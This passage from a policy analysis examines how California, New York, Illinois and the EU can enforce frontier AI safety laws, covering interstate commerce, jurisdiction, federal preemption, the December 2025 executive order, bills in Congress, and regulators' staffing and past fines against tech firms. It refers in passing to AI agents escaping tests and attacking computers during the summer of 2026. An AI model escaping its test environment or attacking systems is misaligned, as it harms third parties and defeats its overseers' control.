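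California can reply that it treats local and outside developers alike and that several of the largest are based in the state. It can also point out that an agent that escapes from a test in Texas can attack a computer in California within seconds. The burden on developers is mainly to write documents and follow their own rules. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that one framework could largely serve for all three, and a company that reports every incident within the shortest deadline satisfies them all.

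That reply works less well for laws that control development itself, such as the limits on training compute proposed in RAISE Act 2.0. A company cannot train the same model at one speed for New York and another for the rest of the country, so New York would in effect set the national limit. *Ross* does not forbid that, but under *Pike* the state would need good evidence that the limit protects its residents.

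Drafters can reduce the risk by applying the law only to companies that do business in the state, recording the local harm they want to prevent, and accepting documents a company has prepared for another state. They should not limit the law to models offered to residents, because that would exclude the internal models involved in the summer's attacks.

### Jurisdiction over companies based elsewhere

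A court also needs power over the defendant. California courts have it over OpenAI and Anthropic, because a company can be sued on any claim in the state where it has its principal place of business (*Daimler v. Bauman*, 2014). New York and Illinois will usually have to rely on *Ford Motor v. Montana* (2021), which allows a state's courts to hear a claim that arises from or relates to business the company deliberately does there. Montana courts could hear a suit over an accident in the state, even though Ford had first sold the car elsewhere, because Ford had long marketed and serviced the same model in Montana.

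A developer could argue that an internal test in San Francisco is unrelated to the subscriptions it sells in New York. If the violation is an unreported incident, the state can easily answer that the company owed the report to New York. The developer's argument is stronger if New York sues because staff in California ignored the company's framework while testing a model that outsiders could not use.

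New York's legislature could largely settle the question of jurisdiction in advance. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed Pennsylvania to treat a company's registration to do business in the state as consent to be sued there. Large frontier developers already have to file a disclosure statement in New York, and the legislature could require them to consent in that statement to being sued in the state's courts under the RAISE Act. The requirement should cover only those claims, because Justice Samuel Alito, whose vote decided *Mallory*, suggested that consent covering claims with no link to the state might violate the Commerce Clause.

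A state that wins a judgment may still be unable to collect it. States must normally honour one another's court judgments, but there is an exception for penalties that punish an offence against the public. In 2011 Nevada's supreme court used this exception to refuse to enforce a California judgment for civil penalties against a billboard company. New York can avoid the problem if a developer has bank accounts or paying customers in the state. A judgment may be worth very little against a foreign developer that has no American assets and only releases model weights for download.

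### Preemption and the December 2025 executive order

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law preempts, or displaces, state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can infer preemption if federal law leaves no room for state rules, if a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or if the state rule obstructs the federal one.

In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California requirement that large platforms block deceptive AI-made election content, because a 1996 federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Frontier developers have no comparable statute to invoke, since Congress has not passed a law on the safety of their models.

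President Donald Trump tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order on 11 December 2025. White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives instructions to federal officials:

- The US Attorney General must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Secretary of Commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that may compel developers to disclose information unconstitutionally.
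- States on that list lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Agencies must also consider making other grants conditional on a promise not to enforce such laws.
- The FCC must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC must explain when federal law preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.
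- White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws.

None of this invalidates SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. A president's order has the force of law only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to follow an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas because Congress had not authorised him to override state law. Trump's order also calls for legislation, which would be unnecessary if the order could override state law by itself.

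The agencies have limited power too. Under *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), an agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it authority over the subject. The FCC regulates communications and would struggle to show that its authority covers safety reports about AI models. The instruction to the FTC barely concerns frontier safety laws, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a model to alter its answers.

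The funding conditions could limit state enforcement more, because they don't require the federal government to win in court. A governor who needs a federal grant might agree not to enforce the state's AI law while the grant lasts. Congress can attach conditions to grants, but it must state them clearly, and a state could argue that Congress never approved this condition. A state legislature worried about such a deal could provide that only a new statute can suspend enforcement.

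#### What the Justice Department has done in court

On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as lending and hiring. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the department's move as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order.

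It is uncertain whether the suit was part of the task force's work. The Justice Department did not immediately answer when asked, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Axios also noted that Colorado's was the only state law the order named, and that the Commerce Department's list had been due by 11 March.

The intervention helped change Colorado's law without a final ruling. According to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), the state replaced the law with a version that drops the mandatory bias audits and takes effect in January 2027, and a federal court paused enforcement in the meantime.

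In August 2026 the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) explains that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in a dispute between other parties. The department did not sue or join the case.

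Neither case helps the department much against a frontier safety law. SB 53 does not mention race or sex, so the department cannot make the equal protection argument. The executive order suggests two other arguments, based on interstate commerce and compelled speech, but a developer can make both at least as well as the federal government.

The administration has also begun to make its own safety demands. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In November the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to act as its main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The department could still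 sue California, but it would have to argue that publishing a safety framework is an excessive burden while the White House is demanding audits.

### The bills in Congress

Congress, unlike the president, can override state laws, but in 2026 its main proposals moved from overriding state laws on frontier developers towards leaving them in place. A House draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that the draft could have displaced the three state laws on frontier developers but not laws of "general applicability". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the preemption made it harmful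 on balance.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have overridden "new" state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to Policy Gradients. If "new" meant laws passed after the Act, SB 53 would have survived, but California could not have strengthened it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Trahan's November revision instead sets minimum federal requirements, which states could exceed but not relax. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision.

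Two stronger proposals followed in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would instead override some state laws, although Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

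| Proposal | Main federal power | What it would leave to states |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | National framework for frontier developers | General laws; frontier laws could lose force for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Oversight of frontier development and deployment | Existing frontier laws, if "new" means later ones; general control over how people use AI |
| FRONTIER Act (November revision) | Independent evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Stronger state laws |
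| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, limits on the growth of capabilities | Stronger state laws |
| Anthropic's draft | A court can block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Some state laws overridden; wording under revision |

A federal law without a preemption clause can still displace state law if the two conflict. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a state claim that the warning was inadequate, because the manufacturer could have strengthened the label without breaking federal law. By the same reasoning, federal approval under the MONITOR Act would not excuse a developer that hid an incident from New York.

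A state order to withdraw a federally approved model would be more vulnerable. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, so the Supreme Court barred a state claim that a car should have had an airbag. If the federal regulator deliberately left AI developers a choice of safeguards, a state that required a particular one could lose for the same reason.

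The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which SB 53 does not. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so state enforcers would still handle most enforcement until then.

Congress could avoid years of litigation by expressly stating that states keep their penalties, their investigative powers and their general consumer and nuisance laws. States can guard against broader federal preemption by making each duty severable, so that a court can strike down one and leave the rest. Under the June draft, an Attorney General could probably still have sued a developer for deceiving customers, but not by using a violation of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice.

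A state could also put safety terms into its own contracts for AI systems. In his order, Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on government procurement, and courts generally let a state choose its suppliers as any other customer would. A developer that broke such a term would owe the state whatever the contract provided, even if Congress had preempted SB 53. But the state could enforce these terms only against companies that chose to sell to it.

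## Staff, money and the record against large technology firms

An authority with strong legal powers may still lack the capacity to use them. It needs enough people, the right expertise, money, independence from companies and politicians, and time to finish a case before the evidence disappears or the limitation period ends. With money it can hire people and acquire expertise, but only slowly.

### The AI Office

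*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office has 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Other counts of the safety team range from 36, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), to "over 40", in a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but according to Soares they still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) instead describes them as an expansion already under way.

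Christoph notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The compliance and safety teams together have 72, which is 45 per cent of the recommended number. If all 38 new posts went to them, they would have 110. Even 72 may overstate the number working on enforcement, because Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that it is only about 35. Christoph adds that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, gives the office more to supervise, including AI systems that a provider builds on its own model.

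The office also has trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Applicants must be EU citizens, and some take other jobs while waiting months for an answer. The UK's AISI can hire most nationalities and pay more than usual civil service rates. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and started with £100 million, over twice the AI Office's €46.5 million.

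### California and New York

Fewer figures are public for the American enforcers. Bonta said in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). Two estimates from 2025 give some idea of what such work costs.

California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out SB 53, and said it could not absorb the cost, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025). The estimate assumed that the department would receive the incident reports, a job that legislators later gave to the Office of Emergency Services. But it also predates the summer of 2026, when the department faced a case involving OpenAI's agents that was much larger than one over a late report.

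A separate bill, SB 69, would have required the department to build general expertise in AI. The department put the cost at $7 million a year for 28 staff, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis. Legislators held the bill in committee in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB69*, 2025), so Bonta had to start his programme without it.

New York's funding for DIGIT is more secure, because large frontier developers pay for the office through a levy. The levy does not appear to cover the Attorney General's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which will bring the larger cases. EconoTimes reports that the unit was already hiring when James announced it on 17 November. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit also covers privacy, scams, chatbots and intimate images, so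 its staff will have to divide their time between the RAISE Act and more common complaints.

| Enforcer | People | Money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 72 in the compliance and safety teams | EU budget | Slow hiring and low pay |
| California Attorney General | 8, by the 2025 estimate for SB 53 | About $2 million a year, by the same estimate | No dedicated source of funds |
| New York's DIGIT | New office | Levy on large frontier developers | Cannot sue for the larger penalties |
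| New York Attorney General's unit | Hiring under way | Apparently the ordinary state budget | Many other laws to enforce |

### What happened after earlier fines

European regulators have fined large technology companies for years, so their record offers some evidence of what an AI enforcer can expect. The cases below arose under competition law, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (DSA) for online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms treat users and rivals.

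| Case | From opening to decision | Fine | Challenge | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, shopping results (competition law) | November 2010 to June 2017 | €2.42 billion | Google lost in 2024 | Let rival shopping services bid for space |
| Meta, advertising (GDPR, Ireland) | May 2018 to January 2023 | €390 million | Meta appealed | Its legal justification, twice |
| Meta, data transfers (GDPR, Ireland) | August 2020 to May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Meta appealed | Little, after a new EU–US agreement |
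| X (DSA) | December 2023 to December 2025 | €120 million | X appealed | Not yet clear |
| Apple (DMA) | March 2024 to April 2025 | €500 million | Apple appealed | App Store terms, but with new fees |
| Meta, advertising (DMA) | March 2024 to April 2025 | €200 million | Meta appealed | Offered less personalised advertising |

Companies have paid very little of what they have been fined in Ireland, where many large technology firms have their European headquarters. Between 2020 and early 2026, the Irish regulator imposed just over €4 billion in fines on all companies and collected about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent. It cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal delays that confirmation. A company gains less by challenging a European Commission fine, because it has to pay or provide a bank guarantee while the challenge is pending.

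A company can take years to change its conduct even after it loses, as Meta did with personalised advertising. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Meta argued that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for this purpose. The Irish regulator rejected that argument in January 2023. Meta switched to a different legal justification in April and began asking for consent in November, offering a paid subscription to people who refused. The Commission ruled in April 2025 that this choice broke the DMA. In December 2025, more than seven and a half years after the first complaints, Meta agreed to offer an option with less personalised advertising from January 2026.

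In the data transfer case, the regulator gave Meta the largest fine in GDPR history and ordered it to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States. Before the deadline, the Commission approved a new agreement that made such transfers lawful, so Meta could continue them.

X had sold its blue "verified" badges without properly checking buyers' identities, kept an inadequate archive of its advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. Apple had stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It changed its terms in June 2025, when it faced further daily penalties, but replaced some restrictions with new charges.

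The Commission took more than six and a half years to decide the Google Shopping case, but only 13 months to decide the later Apple and Meta cases under the DMA. This is largely because the DMA prohibits specific conduct by the largest platforms, so the Commission does not have to prove harm to competition in each case. Enforcing a specific duty to report an incident by a fixed date should likewise take less time than proving that a company managed risk badly.

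### Why enforcement has been slow or weak

#### Information held by the company

A company knows more about its conduct than the regulator does. This is a serious problem in a case about an escaped AI agent, where the decisive records are internal. The case over Meta's advertising took more than four years mainly because of procedure and a dispute between regulators. The company's knowledge advantage can't explain that delay, since the contract terms at issue were public.

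The Irish regulator had proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. Other national regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board required a higher fine. In the transfer case, the Irish regulator had proposed no fine. The Irish regulator had the facts and the staff to decide both cases, but it took a milder view of them than its counterparts did, and more staff would not have changed that view.

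#### The cost of litigation

A large company can afford to contest a case for years, and the regulator's lawyers assigned to that case can't work on others. Google's challenge in the shopping case lasted almost seven years. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025.

If California has eight people working on SB 53 and three of them handle complaints and monitoring, a case that takes 15 staff-years would occupy the other five for three years. Other developers that learned of this would have good reason to think they were less likely to be penalized, whatever the statute's maximum penalty.

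#### Movement of staff

Officials who hope to work for a company later may treat it gently, but the evidence is mixed. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied SEC lawyers who had worked on accounting cases and found that those who later joined firms defending companies had generally enforced the law more aggressively. They may have wanted to show future employers how good they were. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), however, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

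Model evaluators are probably more like the patent examiners than the lawyers. Lawyers gain a public reputation by winning cases, but few outsiders can check an evaluator's decision to accept a doubtful safeguard, and only a handful of companies would pay for an evaluator's skills. An agency can reduce the risk that evaluators favour future employers by having several people review each judgement. It could also bar staff from joining a developer for a year or two after leaving, but this would make hiring even harder.

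People also move from technology companies to regulators. In 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as one of its data protection commissioners, and privacy groups protested. Suspicion that she favours Meta could damage a regulator that already has a reputation for leniency, although the appointment does not prove that she does.

The public evidence about the AI Office is more about losing expertise than about regulatory capture. Transformer found at least two people who left it in 2025, both for AISI, another public body.

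#### Political and trade pressure

There is good evidence that the Commission has faced political pressure, but less evidence that the pressure has had an effect. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner reportedly delayed a fine on Google over its advertising technology because of talks with Washington. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine within days, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. After the fine on X, the US government barred a former EU commissioner and four campaigners from entering the country. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the DMA, and Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports.

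The threats have not stopped the Commission from issuing fines, but they may have made the fines smaller. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, and Apple and Meta were each fined less than 0.2 per cent. But the Commission also had legal reasons for caution, because the law was new and the breaches had been fairly short.

A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a stronger reaction, because Washington treats frontier AI as a strategic industry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the Commission's leaders had not decided by late September whether to increase regulation, partly because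 they feared the economic and geopolitical consequences. State attorneys general have more freedom because they are not responsible for trade talks, although they face pressure over federal grants.

### Ways to build capacity

#### Levies and higher pay

A levy makes the companies that create the need for supervision pay for it, and protects the regulator from annual budget fights. The amounts would be small for large developers. Ten engineers at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, twice California's estimate for SB 53. If eight large developers split that equally, each would pay $500,000, or 0.0025 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

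The AI Act has no such levy, but the Commission already charges large platforms for supervision under the DSA. Meta and TikTok challenged the charge, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set it, because the Commission had adopted the calculation method in the wrong legal form. A legislature can avoid that problem by writing the method into the statute. It should also let the levy fund the lawyers who sue, which New York apparently has not done.

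Higher pay would help most with the few specialists who can run evaluations. A public agency will never match the top salaries, but AISI has recruited senior researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI by combining better pay with quick hiring and interesting work. The AI Office could shorten its hiring process without more money, though changing its citizenship rule would be harder.

#### Shared experts

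Governments have put much of their technical expertise in bodies that have no enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU, and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. An enforcer could borrow staff from such a body or share a team with other enforcers. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that one group of evaluators could support all three states.

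AISI generally relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily, and they might refuse if its staff testified against them. A shared pool should therefore have its own evaluators for contested cases and use AISI's published methods rather than its confidential results.

#### Joint action by the states

States can also divide the work of a case. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general opposed the chatbot company Character.AI's plan to auction its platform together with the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A joint objection costs each state very little. A trial costs far more, but a coalition can also sustain a long case. The states that reached a settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers had begun investigating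 in 2021.

Joint action by states works best under consumer protection law, which every state has. Only California, New York and Illinois will be able to sue a frontier developer specifically for violating its own safety framework, so a coalition for those cases would be small.

#### Outside counsel

A state can hire a private law firm, either at an hourly rate or for a share of any money recovered. Texas used private firms in its suit against Meta over Facebook's facial recognition. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024, less than two and a half years after the state sued. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), the California Supreme Court allowed such arrangements in public nuisance cases if government lawyers keep control.

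Payment by results gives a law firm a reason to prefer money over an order that would make the developer safer. It also hardly works for SB 53, because a firm that took 20 per cent of a $1 million penalty would earn $200,000, probably less than the case would cost it. Private firms can therefore help with large claims under general law, but to enforce reporting duties the state will need to use its own lawyers or pay private ones by the hour.

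### How a small regulator can still be effective

A frontier AI regulator has few companies to watch. If a dozen providers offer models with systemic risk, the AI Office's 72 compliance and safety staff work out to six per provider. Touzet argues that the office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident before acting.

A small authority can achieve a lot if it can act quickly. Norway's data protection regulator has fewer than 100 staff. In July 2023 it used an emergency power to ban Meta's personalised advertising for three months, and in August it began fining the company 1 million kroner (about $100,000) a day for ignoring the ban. At Norway's request, the European Data Protection Board extended the ban across the EU and its closest neighbours that autumn, and Meta began asking users for consent. The EU's Court of Justice had also ruled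 against Meta that July, so Norway was not solely responsible for the change. But its fines made Meta's existing practice costly within weeks, while the Irish regulator had taken years to reach its decision.

The Commission had a similar success against TikTok. In April 2024 it opened a DSA case about TikTok Lite, an app that paid people to watch videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August, 105 days after the case began, it agreed to withdraw them permanently from the EU. Christoph argues that the Commission's early DSA cases made platforms take the law more seriously even though none led to a fine in the first year. He doesn't measure this effect, but the TikTok case is consistent with his argument.

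In both cases the conduct was public, the regulator could order the company to stop, and the company could comply without giving up its main business. An AI regulator would have the same advantages against a developer that had not published a transparency report. It would have fewer against a developer running dangerous tests in secret, because it would first need logs, witnesses and people able to interpret the evidence.

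Regulators can use AI models to search those logs, which lets a few people review far more material than they could read. Regulators would depend on software from the companies they supervise, unless they ran open-weight models on their own computers. They would still need staff to check the results and defend them in court. Touzet counts roughly 35 AI Office staff working on enforcement, and five contested cases with seven people on each would occupy all of them.
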